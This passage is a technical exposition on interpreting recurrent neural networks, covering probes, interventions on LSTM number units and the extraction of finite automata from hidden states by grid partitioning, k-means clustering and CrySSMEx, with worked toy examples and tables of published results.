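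On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the probe's estimates correlated with the correct values at 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. Another probe identified whether to add or subtract with 93% accuracy on expressions of this length. The network's computation was therefore much closer to the cumulative strategy, which keeps a running total, than to the recursive one.

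The match was not exact. The estimates changed gradually with every symbol, while a true running total changes only at a number. The probe also did badly on expressions such as (5 − (2 − (3 + 7))), in which all the brackets close at the end. These should be easy for the cumulative strategy, because they never require it to go back to an earlier sign.

### Information that a network contains but does not use

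A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain some information, but the network may not use it. Suppose the toy network had a second hidden unit that stored the first symbol of the string, and neither the original unit nor the output depended on this second unit. A probe could read the first symbol from every hidden state, but changing the second unit would never change the output.

Trained networks can also contain grammatical information that their predictions don't reflect. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) trained a network to recover the suffixes of Basque words. Even when the network predicted the wrong suffix, probes could largely recover the grammatical information needed for the right one.

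In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks also encode information that is useless for their task. Their networks classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For one training set, the researchers kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the classification. They then trained probes to distinguish past from present tense in the hidden states.

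One of the designs was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each sentence forwards and backwards. The probe was right 78.4% of the time when the network had trained only on the past tense, and 80.4% when it had trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50%. The network therefore held almost all the tense information whether or not it was useful for the task.

Much of the tense information that the probe detected came from the networks' starting word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. For networks trained on the full data, Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random starting vectors, and the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 74.6% to 63.0%. A probe can therefore detect information that was already in the inputs.

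A probe can also succeed by learning the answers itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this on ELMo, a bidirectional LSTM that produces vectors for words in context. The real task was to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels based on its vector. For the control task, they gave each word a random label and used that label wherever the word occurred. The random labels have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

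| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One layer of hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes score about equally well on the real task, but the one with hidden units can memorise almost any labelling, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer scored 0.6 points higher than its second on parts of speech, but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

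*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to this one. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, whereas in the control task it always has the same label. The best possible model for the control task therefore only memorises each word's label, so the task is very unlike the linguistic one. The objection is fair, because selectivity measures how well a probe can memorise words and could miss an unfair advantage of some other kind.

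Researchers have since adapted the idea to other confounders. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of non-recurrent language models, used control labels to check that its probes detected more than a state's position in the sequence.

A control task tests only the probe, so it cannot establish that the network uses a variable. Ravichander and colleagues had already ruled out memorised words as an explanation for their results by training and testing the probes on different verbs. The hidden states did contain tense information, although the task gave the network no reason to use it.

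### Changing the hidden state

Researchers can test whether a network uses a variable by changing that variable in the hidden state and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues did this in *Under the Hood* (2018), using an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units. The model had to give the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one in sentences where other words separated the subject from the verb. These words sometimes included a noun that differed in number from the subject.

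They first trained probes to read from the hidden state whether the main verb should be singular or plural. A probe on the second layer's activations averaged 90% accuracy over the words of sentences where the model chose the right verb, and 62% where it chose the wrong one. In the latter sentences, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared, which suggested that the model often stored the number badly from the start.

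They therefore intervened immediately after the subject. They paused the model, applied the probe, and calculated the error E between its answer and the correct number. They then moved the hidden state a small step in the direction that reduced this error,

h ← h − 0.5 ∂E/∂h,

and let the model read the rest of the sentence. They made this change to the activations and memory cells of both layers. The share of correct verbs rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar.

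The intervention supplies the correct answer, so it does not make the model better at finding the subject. But changing the hidden state at the subject affected the choice of verb several words later, so the model uses at least part of the information the probe reads. The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the test contained only 41 ordinary sentences and 369 nonsense ones, and the number of correct sentences rose by 3 and 18 respectively. The paper also does not compare the intervention with equally large changes in random directions.

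In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied the same language model with 600 sentences for each condition. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and measured how often the model still preferred the correct verb. Accuracy on the difficult sentences consistently fell to about chance only when they zeroed unit 776 or unit 988.

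| Example | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100% | Little change | Little change |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | Little change |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | Little change | 54.2% |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | Little change |

"Little change" means a fall of less than 10%. Setting a unit to zero can push a network into a hidden state that no real sentence would produce, which might itself cause mistakes. This effect would not easily explain these results, because unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones.

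The gates explain how these units retain the number. At each word, an LSTM updates a unit's stored value as follows:

new value = forget gate × old value + input gate × candidate value.

In "the boy near the cars greets", unit 988 stores the singular when the model reads "boy". The unit's forget gate then stays near 1 and its input gate falls towards 0, so "cars" does not overwrite the stored value. When the model predicts the verb, the output gate opens and the stored grammatical number influences the prediction.

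Lakretz and colleagues then looked for what controls these gates. They trained a linear probe to estimate how many phrases were still open at each word, and examined the units to which it gave the largest weights. One of these, unit 1150, stayed active from the subject to its verb, even when another verb came in between, and its activity dropped sharply afterwards. Its connections push the forget gates of both number units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, so the number units keep their stored values while unit 1150 is active. But units 776 and 988 were the only ones whose removal had such a severe effect, so the number units probably do not depend on unit 1150 alone.

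No single unit was essential for short sentences such as "the boy greets", because other units also carry the number over short distances. A probe trained on the rest of the network could predict the subject's number for a few words, but after the misleading noun "cars" it predicted the number of "cars" instead. Removing ten of these short-range units together lowered accuracy on the easy sentences more than removing random groups of ten. The model therefore stores number in two ways, only one of which is reliable after a misleading noun.

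The long-range mechanism resembles part of an automaton, with one state for a singular subject, one for a plural subject, and rules for when to keep or replace the current state. Lakretz and colleagues found it because they already knew that grammatical number matters and could construct sentences to test it, whereas automaton extraction starts without such a hypothesis.

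## Extracting an automaton by dividing the state space into a grid

Giles and colleagues presented the first extraction algorithm in 1991 as "dynamic state partitioning". It divides the state space into equal cells, treats each cell the network reaches as one automaton state, and finds the transitions by running the network. In 2006, Jacobsson called it the most widespread extraction method and noted that almost every paper proposing a new method cited Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*.

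### The search

The algorithm needs the network's functions f and g, its starting hidden state, and a whole number q, the quantisation level.

1. Divide the range of each of the N hidden units into q equal intervals. This cuts the state space into qᴺ cells.
2. Find the cell that contains the starting hidden state. This cell becomes the start state of the automaton, and the starting hidden state becomes the cell's representative.
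3. Take the oldest automaton state that still lacks transitions. For each symbol, apply f to the representative and find the cell that contains the result.
4. If that cell already has an automaton state, add a transition to it. If not, create a new automaton state, add the transition, and keep the hidden state that has just reached the cell as its representative.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every automaton state has a transition for every symbol.
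6. Label each automaton state as accepting or rejecting, according to the network's output for its representative.
7. Minimise the automaton.

The search always takes the oldest state next, so it is breadth first and processes strings of one symbol before strings of two, and so on. Each representative is therefore a hidden state that the network actually reaches, usually after a short string.

The toy network has one hidden unit, so q is also the number of cells. At q = 4 the boundaries are at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The search starts at 0.1, in the first cell. A 1 leads back to 0.1, and a 0 leads to 0.4, in the second cell. From 0.4, a 1 leads back to the first cell and a 0 leads to 0.6, in the third. From 0.6, a 0 leads to 0.9, in the fourth, and from there both symbols lead back to 0.9. No transitions are missing, so the search stops after applying f eight times. The result is the minimal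 DFA.

Coarser grids give a wrong answer.

| q | Boundaries | Representatives | Strings that the automaton accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | All |
| 3 | 0.33 and 0.67 | 0.1 and 0.4 | All |
| 4 | 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 | Those without 000 |

At q = 2, both symbols lead from 0.1 to a value below 0.5, so the search stops with a single accepting state. The upper cell contains 0.6, which the network accepts, and 0.9, which it rejects, but the search never reaches that cell. At q = 3, the search reaches a second cell at 0.4. Reading another 0 leads to 0.6, which lies in the same cell, so the algorithm records a loop and does not process a 0 from 0.6, which would lead to 0.9. Both automata therefore accept 000.

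Any q above 4 also gives the correct automaton, because the cells are then too narrow to contain both 0.4 and 0.6.

### One representative per cell

The extracted automaton is always deterministic, even when the same symbol leads from different hidden states in one cell to different cells. At q = 3, for example, 0.4 and 0.6 are in the same cell, but a 0 keeps 0.4 in that cell and moves 0.6 to the next one. A table of transitions recorded from the running network would contain both outcomes. The search tests each symbol exactly once per cell, from the representative, so no transition is conflicting or missing.

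The procedure therefore always produces a deterministic automaton, so determinism is no evidence that the network itself behaves like an automaton. The choice of representative can also change the result. If 0.6 had represented the middle cell at q = 3, the extracted automaton would have rejected every string containing 00. The toy network always passes through 0.4 first, but Omlin and Giles point out that in a larger network the representative may depend on the order in which the search tries the symbols. Minimisation removes the difference only if the automata accept the same language, and the two for the toy network accept different languages.

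The number of cells grows quickly with q, from 256 at q = 2 to 100 million at q = 10 for a network with eight hidden units. But the search opens a cell only when a representative leads there, and it applies f once for each symbol in each cell it opens. If the network's hidden states form a few compact clusters, most transitions soon lead back to cells that are already open. If they spread across the cube, the search can open many more cells, and in the worst case it opens them all.

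### Choosing q

When the language is unknown, nobody can tell from a single automaton whether the grid was too coarse. Giles and colleagues therefore extracted automata at several values of q, from networks of different sizes with different starting weights. They chose the minimised automaton that appeared most often and had few states.

The researchers tested this method on a 10-state automaton that a program had generated at random and that they said they hadn't looked at beforehand. They trained two second-order networks with six hidden units and two with ten, using the first 1,000 strings in alphabetical order. Three of the four networks learned the training set in time. The researchers extracted the same 10-state automaton from the successful six-unit network at q = 2, 3 and 4, and from one of the ten-unit networks at q = 2. At other values of q, the automata all differed and usually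 had more than 100 states. The researchers chose the recurring automaton, which matched the original exactly.

The experiment is small, but the agreement is unlikely to be an accident of the grid. The two networks had different numbers of units and different weights, and the grids divided their state spaces into different numbers of cells. The recurring automaton must therefore reflect something both networks learned from the strings.

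Omlin and Giles later proposed a simpler rule that needs only one network. They extract an automaton at q = 2, then at q = 3, and so on, and stop at the first consistent one, meaning one that classifies every training string correctly. For the toy network, any training string that contains 000 rules out q = 2 and q = 3, and the rule selects q = 4.

An automaton that is consistent with the training set can still be wrong about other strings. Omlin and Giles extracted consistent automata from one network at q = 3, 6 and 8. The one at q = 3 was correct, while the other two were larger and made mistakes outside the training set. In all their experiments, the first consistent automaton had the fewest states. They explain its advantage by Occam's razor, arguing that a large automaton tends to fit peculiarities of the training strings.

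The rule assumes that some grid is fine enough. *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Tiňo, Horne and colleagues, 1995) reports Casey's proof that such a grid exists for networks that perform correctly even with some noise in their hidden states. The proof guarantees a finite number of cells, but there may still be too many to search. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) reports that no method is yet known for setting q in advance, so researchers try several values.

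### Errors of the networks and of their automata

To measure how good the extracted automata are, Omlin and Giles trained networks on another random 10-state language over 0 and 1. They listed 1,000 strings from the shortest up, alternating between members and non-members, and made five training sets from the first 50, 100, 300, 700 and 1,000. There are 1,023 binary strings of up to nine symbols, so even the largest set probably contained few strings much longer than nine symbols. They trained 25 second-order networks, each with eight hidden units, on each set. They then extracted automata at every q from 2 to 10 and discarded the inconsistent ones.

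The table gives the average percentage of strings that the networks and their first consistent automata misclassified. The first test used all strings up to length 15 (about 65,000), and the second used 1,000 random strings of length 100.

| Training strings | Network, up to length 15 | Automaton, up to length 15 | Network, length 100 | Automaton, length 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.02 |
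| 700 | 1.63 | 0.10 | 7.07 | 1.35 |
| 300 | 9.74 | 3.21 | 26.23 | 12.00 |
| 100 | 38.09 | 38.19 | 48.50 | 38.52 |
| 50 | 57.96 | 39.53 | 61.17 | 42.91 |

With 1,000 training strings, the automata were almost perfect, although the networks misclassified nearly one in twenty strings of length 100. With 300 training strings, the automata's error rate was roughly half the networks' on the long strings and a third of it on the short ones. With 100 training strings, neither the networks nor the automata were of much use.

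Omlin and Giles conclude that the smallest consistent automaton "always outperformed the trained network and all other extracted DFAs", but their figures contain exceptions. With 100 training strings, the networks did very slightly better than the automata on strings up to length 15. With 50 training strings, the automata from finer grids had a slightly lower average error than the first consistent ones, although the difference was within the margin of error. Choosing the smallest consistent automaton works when the network has largely learned the language.

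Part of the automata's accuracy might come from the selection rule, which uses the correct labels of the training strings to choose among up to nine automata extracted from each network. But with 1,000 training strings, even the consistent automata that were not selected misclassified only 0.18% of the strings up to length 15, less than a quarter of the networks' error.

### How an automaton can be better than its network

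An automaton that follows a loop returns to exactly the same state each time, whereas a network returns only to a nearby hidden state, and the small difference feeds into the next step. In *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) attribute the poor performance of trained networks on long strings to the combination of the squashing function σ and the recurrent connections.

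To illustrate the effect, suppose that a 1 in the toy network leads from 0.1 to 0.11 instead of back to 0.1, and that each further 1 adds another 0.01 until the hidden state reaches 0.4. A 0 still leads from any of the values below 0.4 to 0.4. After thirty 1s at the start of a string, the hidden state is 0.4, as if the network had just read a 0. If two 0s follow, it moves to 0.6 and then to 0.9, and the network rejects the string even though it does not contain 000.

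At q = 4 the extraction misses this error. A 1 moves the state from 0.1 to 0.11, which is in the same cell, so the search records a loop. It never applies a second 1 from 0.11, so the drift doesn't build up, and the result is the correct DFA for the language. At q = 100, 0.10 and 0.11 lie in different cells. The search follows the drift from cell to cell up to 0.4, and the extracted automaton rejects thirty 1s followed by 00, as the network does.

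Tiňo and colleagues found this kind of drift in a trained network. They used a machine with four states, A to D. The symbol b leads from A to B, from B to C and from C to D, while a leaves every state unchanged. The network had two recurrent units and had to output a number identifying the current state. Its training strings contained at most five a's in a row, and the network handled all of them correctly.

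The researchers then examined how the hidden state changed as the network read the symbol a repeatedly. A stable loop needs a point to which the hidden state returns after a small disturbance. The network had such points for A and D but not for B and C. Reading b instead put the hidden state close to the border between the two stable regions, where it moved slowly enough to give the right output for a while. The outputs stayed correct for eight a's after b and for ten after bb. With more a's, the hidden state for B drifted to the stable point for D, and the one for C to the stable point for A. Tiňo and colleagues note that one can still extract the correct four-state machine from such a network if the grid separates the four regions and the search uses only short strings.

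Breadth-first search favours short strings. The hidden states it uses to represent cells mostly come from strings no longer than those in the training set, so they have had little time to drift, and the search stops following a path once it returns to a cell the search has already visited. Omlin and Giles observed that a network run on a large test set, especially one with many long strings, enters many more cells than the search does. The automaton has no states for those extra cells, so it cannot describe what the network does there.

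### What the improvement costs in fidelity

An automaton and its network disagree on any string that only one of them classifies correctly, so their rate of disagreement is at least the difference between their error rates. For the networks trained on 1,000 strings, the error rates at length 100 were 4.61% and 0.02%, so the automata disagreed with their networks on at least 4.59% of the strings. For the networks trained on 50 strings, the minimum on the shorter test is about 18%.

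In the altered toy network, the coarse grid gave the more accurate automaton and the fine grid gave the more faithful one. Omlin and Giles's results on 1,000 random strings of length 1,000 fit the same pattern. The table gives the average percentage of errors.

| Training strings | Network | First consistent automaton | Consistent automata from finer grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59 | 0.02 | 4.41 |
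| 700 | 7.68 | 0.92 | 6.79 |
| 300 | 25.89 | 12.39 | 24.93 |

The automata from finer grids made almost as many errors as the networks. They may have overfitted the training strings, as Omlin and Giles suppose, or reproduced the networks' own drift. Deciding between these explanations would require checking whether the automata and the networks failed on the same strings, but the paper gives only the error rates. Jacobsson found no study before 2006 that measured fidelity separately from accuracy.

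The better q therefore depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to learn an unknown language from examples should stop at the first consistent automaton and can then discard the network. Someone who wants to know how the network will behave on long strings should be wary of that automaton, because it may leave out the network's failures on those strings. The rule for choosing q cannot detect this omission. Omlin and Giles trained their networks until they classified every training string correctly, so a consistent automaton agrees with its network on all of those strings, and the rule doesn't involve checking any others.

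### Extraction during training

Because the search only needs to run the network, it also works before training has finished. Giles and colleagues extracted automata repeatedly while a second-order network with four hidden units learned Tomita's language 4. The first automata had few states. The number of states then rose, more so at larger values of q, and fell as the network learned the language. From then on, the minimised automaton had four states, the correct number, at every q they tried.

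The researchers could thus see the network settle on a rule without testing it on new strings. An error curve would not have shown this, since many different automata can fit the same training strings. The size of a single automaton would not have been enough either, because a small automaton early in training may mean only that the hidden states have not yet spread out and the network hardly distinguishes one string from another.

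Agreement across several values of q is more informative. Jacobsson describes a 1992 paper by Omlin, Giles and Clifford Miller that used this agreement to judge how well a network would generalise when no separate test set was available. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, studied networks that may have learned languages no finite automaton can recognise. According to Jacobsson, they refined the grid and took continued growth in the number of states as a sign that the network's language was not regular. But drift can produce similar growth, as in the altered toy network, whose automaton is small at q = 4 and much larger at q = 100. Growth over a limited range of q is therefore weak evidence that the language is not regular.

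An automaton extracted partway through training could also guide the rest of it. Omlin and Giles could program part of a known automaton into a network's weights, and they found that networks given this knowledge at the start learned much faster. They proposed alternating extraction with this programming, so that each extracted automaton would determine the network's size and serve as the starting point for the next round of training. They left testing this idea to future work.

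### Networks with many units

All these results come from networks with at most ten hidden units. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried the grid on GRUs trained on random regular languages, most of which had ten-state minimal DFAs over a three-letter alphabet. Even at q = 2, the grid for the smallest network had 2⁵⁰ cells, about a quadrillion. The search did not finish within 1,000 seconds for any network, and the incomplete automata often had more than 60,000 states.

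An incomplete automaton can classify a string only if it has every transition the string requires. Almost no strings of length 1,000 met this condition. On those that did, the automata often agreed with the networks more than 99% of the time. Weiss and colleagues suggest that the grid may have divided the state space well, or that it may have had so many cells that nearly every hidden state had one to itself.

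In the second case the automaton would only record the network's answer for each prefix. There are 88,573 strings of up to ten letters over a three-letter alphabet, so the search would use up 60,000 separate states before covering them all. High fidelity on the covered strings would then be no evidence of high fidelity on longer ones.

The coarsest usable grid is q = 2, which makes one cut per unit, since q = 1 makes none. The grid has to cut every unit, including those that don't affect the result. If a network carries the relevant information in five of its fifty units, the other forty-five can split each useful cell into as many as 2⁴⁵ pieces. Minimisation would merge equivalent pieces, but only after the search had found them all.

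Another drawback, for networks that predict the next symbol, is that the search tries every symbol in every cell, although many of those combinations never occur in the sequences the network has learned. In a network trained on the Reber grammar, for example, it would try a P after TX, where the grammar allows only X or S. Jacobsson expects many of the resulting states and transitions to be irrelevant to the task, and the waste increases with the size of the alphabet.

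Later methods often kept the search but replaced the grid. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) describes a method that still takes a single sample from each region but uses the resulting automaton only to check another automaton. An earlier alternative was to record the network's hidden states and then cluster them, so that the data determine the regions and the number of regions does not depend on the number of units.

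## Extracting an automaton by clustering recorded states

Clustering methods fit the regions to the hidden states recorded as the trained network processes sample strings. As with the grid, each region becomes one state of the automaton, which is then minimised.

### Fitting regions to the recorded hidden states

Watrous and Kuhn's method was the closest to the grid. They divided the range of each hidden unit into intervals, then split some and merged others based on the data to get a small, deterministic automaton. Jacobsson finds their description of the splitting vague and suspects that the user had to make some of the decisions.

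Many later methods use k-means clustering, which works on all the hidden units at once. The user chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres in the state space, often at random. It assigns each recorded hidden state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of the states assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the sum of squared distances between the states and their centres, though the result can depend on where the centres started.

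A self-organising map also has a fixed number of centres, but it links some of them as neighbours. For each recorded hidden state, the algorithm moves the nearest centre and its neighbours a little towards that state. Jacobsson reports that Tiňo and Šajda used a star-shaped map of this kind in 1995 to extract automata from second-order networks. By 2006 he had listed eight ways of dividing the state space, including the grid, but had found no study that compared them.

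On a long random string, the toy network's hidden state is on average 0.1 seven times, 0.4 four times and 0.6 twice before it reaches 0.9 and stays there. With k = 3, at least two of the four values must share a cluster. The sum of squared distances is smallest when 0.4 and 0.6 share one, and the centre of that cluster is about 0.47.

With k = 4, each value can have its own cluster, but this depends on every rejecting hidden state being exactly 0.9. In a random string of 100 symbols, about 87 of the recorded hidden states are rejecting. If they varied around 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the sum of squared distances would be smaller with two clusters for the rejecting states and one for 0.4 and 0.6 together than with the correct four clusters. Because k-means gives more weight to regions that the sample visits often, k may have to be larger than the number of states in the minimal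 DFA.

### Searching or sampling for transitions

The automaton still needs transitions between the clusters. Jacobsson describes a 1993 method by Zeng, Goodman and Smyth that searches like the grid method, but applies each symbol to the centre of each cluster. The resulting automaton is always complete and deterministic. However, a cluster's centre is an average, which may not be a hidden state the network ever reaches. In the toy network's middle cluster, the search would start from 0.47, although the network only has 0.4 or 0.6 there.

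Sampling takes the transitions from the recordings instead. If the hidden state moved from one cluster to another when the network read a 0, the automaton gets that transition. The amount of computation depends on the total length of the sample strings, and sampling skips combinations of cluster and symbol that never occur in the task.

But sampling can produce conflicting or missing transitions. Transitions conflict when the same symbol leads from one cluster to several others. A transition is missing when the network never reads a given symbol from a given cluster while processing the sample. For example, if no sample string for the toy network continued after 000, the recordings would contain no transitions from the rejecting cluster.

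Long random strings produce the following transitions in the toy network with k = 3.

| Cluster | Verdict | On 0 | On 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0.1} | Accept | To {0.4, 0.6} | Stays |
| {0.4, 0.6} | Accept | Stays in 2/3 of cases, to {0.9} in 1/3 | To {0.1} |
| {0.9} | Reject | Stays | Stays |

A 0 takes the network from the hidden state 0.4 to 0.6, which is in the same cluster, and from 0.6 to 0.9, which is outside it. Half of the symbols that follow 0.4 are 1s, so the network reaches 0.6 only half as often as 0.4. The 0s that keep the network in the cluster therefore outnumber those that take it out by two to one.

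One response to a conflict is to cluster again. Jacobsson reports that Manolios and Fanelli did this in 1994, starting from new random centres each time until they got a deterministic automaton, with no guarantee that they would. On the toy network with k = 3, they would never have finished, because three clusters without conflicts would form a three-state automaton for the strings without 000, and no such automaton exists.

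### The majority rule and the rescue state

In *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks* (1998), Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues described a simpler repair. When transitions conflict, they keep only the most frequent one. When a transition is missing, the automaton moves to a fixed "rescue state" and gives a fixed output.

For the toy network, the majority rule keeps the loop on 0 in the middle cluster and discards the transition to {0.9}. The automaton then cannot reach its only rejecting state, so it accepts every string. It correctly classifies 54% of strings up to length 10, but only about one in 3,800 strings of length 100. Changing the mix of symbols would not help, because if each symbol is a 0 with probability p, the fraction of 0s that lead out of the middle cluster is p/(1 + p), which is below one half for every p below 1.

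Schellhammer and colleagues used the rule on a simple recurrent network trained on 106 sentences from a 1950s primary-school reader. They replaced the words with ten categories, such as noun, verb and sentence boundary, and trained the network to predict the next category. The network had nine hidden units and predicted 69% of the training text correctly. They clustered its hidden states with k-means, built automata with 6 to 22 states, and tested them on the same text.

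| States | Transitions found | Transitions possible | Steps with a missing transition | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 34 | 60 | 0.9% | 43% |
| 8 | 39 | 80 | 1.4% | 54% |
| 12 | 53 | 120 | 0.5% | 57% |
| 18 | 62 | 180 | 1.6% | 60% |
| 22 | 68 | 220 | 4.2% | 59% |

More than two thirds of the possible transitions in the 22-state automaton never occurred in the text. A search would have tried all of them. The missing transitions did little harm here, but the test used the same text that the clusters and transitions came from. New sentences would probably require more of the missing transitions.

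To test the rescue state, the researchers removed the rare transitions from a ten-state automaton. This left 23 of its 45 transitions. The share of steps with a missing transition rose from 1.7% to 10.3%, but the score fell only from 53% to 52%. They then tried each of the ten states as the rescue state and got scores between 49% and 54%. Their default, the state the automaton typically enters earliest in a sentence, was among the better choices.

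The automata are easier to read than the network's weights, but they don't predict very well. A model that predicts each category from the previous two reached 62% accuracy with 42 rules, while the 18-state automaton reached 60% with 62 rules. The automaton also can't be a close description of the network. The network reached 69% on the same text, so their predictions differed on at least 9% of it.

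### Keeping the conflicts as probabilities

A stochastic machine keeps all the recorded outcomes. If n(i, a, j) is the number of times that the symbol a led from cluster i to cluster j, the machine makes this move with probability

p(j | i, a) = n(i, a, j) / Σₘ n(i, a, m).

While reading a string, the machine has a probability πᵢ of being in each cluster i. The symbol a changes these probabilities to

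πⱼ′ = Σᵢ πᵢ p(j | i, a).

The toy network rejects 000 and accepts 00100, but the stochastic machine with k = 3 accepts each string with probability 4/9. In 000, the first 0 leads to the middle cluster, and each of the other two keeps the machine there with probability 2/3. In 00100, two of the 0s likewise each carry a 1/3 probability of rejection.

The machine has the right frequencies, but it treats the outcome of each 0 in the middle cluster as an independent random draw. The toy network is deterministic. After it enters this cluster, the next 0 always keeps it there, and another 0 directly after that always takes it out. The probabilities arise because the partition puts the hidden states 0.4 and 0.6 in the same cluster.

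In 1998, Tiňo and Vojtek extracted stochastic machines from networks that predicted symbols derived from a chaotic laser. According to Jacobsson, they divided the state space with a self-organising map and counted transitions, first while the network read the training sequence and then while it ran on its own, using each prediction as the next input. They compared the probabilities of the strings the networks generated with those in the original sequence.

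Jacobsson expects a stochastic machine to be more faithful than a deterministic one built from the same clusters. He also points out that Tiňo and Vojtek did not include the network's outputs in their machines or report how well the machines matched the networks. Later work on weighted automata for language models also extracts probabilities, but these are the probabilities the network itself assigns to the next symbol.

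### CrySSMEx

Jacobsson's own algorithm, the Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor or CrySSMEx (2006), uses the conflicts to find where the partition is too coarse. The user doesn't choose the number of regions. "Substochastic" means the probabilities may add up to less than 1, which happens when transitions are missing. *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing* (Jacobsson, Frank and Federici) describes a version that attaches outputs to states, as a DFA does.

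1. Run the network on sample strings and record each hidden state, the next symbol, the resulting hidden state and the output.
2. Treat the whole state space as one region.
3. Count the transitions and outputs to build a stochastic machine.
4. Find every region whose hidden states give different outputs, and label each of these hidden states with its output.
5. Find every region with a single output but conflicting transitions. Choose the symbol whose result is most uncertain, as measured by entropy, and label the hidden states that precede it with the region it leads to.
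6. Split these regions so that hidden states with different labels fall into different regions, and build the machine again.
7. Merge regions if no recorded continuation gives different outputs from them, and rebuild the machine.
8. Return to step 4 unless the machine is deterministic.

On the toy network, the first round separates the rejecting value 0.9 from the accepting values {0.1, 0.4, 0.6}. In the accepting region, a 1 always leads back into the region, but a 0 leads out of it in one case in seven. The second round therefore splits off 0.6, the value from which a 0 leads out. In the remaining region {0.1, 0.4}, a 0 leads from 0.1 back into the region but from 0.4 to 0.6, so the third round separates these two values. The resulting machine has four states and no conflicts, and is the minimal DFA.

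The minimisation algorithm makes the same splits in the same order when it runs on the DFA for this language. CrySSMEx applies the idea to the recorded hidden states, before a finished automaton exists. The distance between 0.4 and 0.6 doesn't matter as long as the algorithm can draw a boundary between them.

Merging is harder when transitions are missing, because two regions may look alike only because there is too little data to tell them apart. A region with no recorded continuations is compatible with every region that has the same output, and these can include regions known to differ from each other. Jacobsson originally merged regions only if they were compatible with exactly the same other regions. The later version merges more freely. Its designers warn that a region without outgoing transitions could cause far too much merging, though this didn't happen in their experiment.

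Jacobsson and colleagues tested CrySSMEx on a network with 1,000 recurrent units, for which even the coarsest grid would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cells. The recurrent weights were random and fixed, and training changed only the layers that turned the hidden state into a prediction of the next word. In the training sentences, "girl" and "woman" appeared only as subjects, and "boy" and "man" only as objects. The researchers reversed these roles in 200 test sentences, such as "boys that see girl like woman". The network's top prediction was still grammatical at every word, and they used CrySSMEx to find out how the network produced these predictions.

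After one round, the machine had five states, one for each class of predicted word. Almost every noun led to the state that predicts "that". This gave the network a simple way to handle nouns in unfamiliar roles, because a relative clause may follow any noun in this grammar. After the second round, the machine had seven states, which separated singular from plural nouns so that the verb after "that" agreed with the noun at the start of the sentence.

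The algorithm produced a deterministic machine after 38 rounds, but it was too large to read. Many of its states were based on very few observations, as one would expect from only 200 sentences, each with six words and an end marker. The machine accurately describes the recorded sentences, but the researchers did not test it on others. The smaller machines from earlier rounds were more informative, even though they still contained conflicts.

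CrySSMEx suits this network particularly well because the recurrent weights are untrained. The distances between hidden states therefore probably reflect the most recent words, regardless of how the network uses them. Clustering by distance would tend to group the states by those words, whereas CrySSMEx starts from the network's predictions, which depend on the trained layers.

### How often clustering finds the correct automaton

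Wang and colleagues (2017) combined k-means with the majority rule and tested how reliably this works on second-order networks. For each Tomita language, they trained ten networks, each with a different random starting hidden state, and extracted an automaton at every k from 3 to 15. Of the 130 automata per language, the share that classified every test string correctly ranged from 50% for language 3 to 100% for language 1, and averaged 75%.

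These rates understate how well the method works with a suitable k. The minimal DFA for language 3 has five states, so the runs with k = 3 and k = 4 could not have produced it. The training strings also had at least three symbols, and the automata needed extra states to treat shorter strings as a separate case. The automata for language 3 typically had six states and those for language 7 had seven. At larger values of k, accuracy was much higher and varied little between networks.

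The size of the network also mattered. For language 3, Wang and colleagues could not extract the correct automaton from a network with eight hidden units at any k from 6 to 20. With nine or ten units they needed a k above 12, and with more than ten units nearly every k worked. They suggest that larger networks separate their hidden states better.

They also extracted automata during training and tested them on 100,000 strings of length 200.

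| Language | Passes through the training data | Network's errors | Automaton's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8,451 | 99,771 |
| 3 | 20 | 53 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 34,390 | 49,762 |
| 4 | 10 | 28,179 | 0 |
| 5 | 630 | 7,953 | 8,035 |
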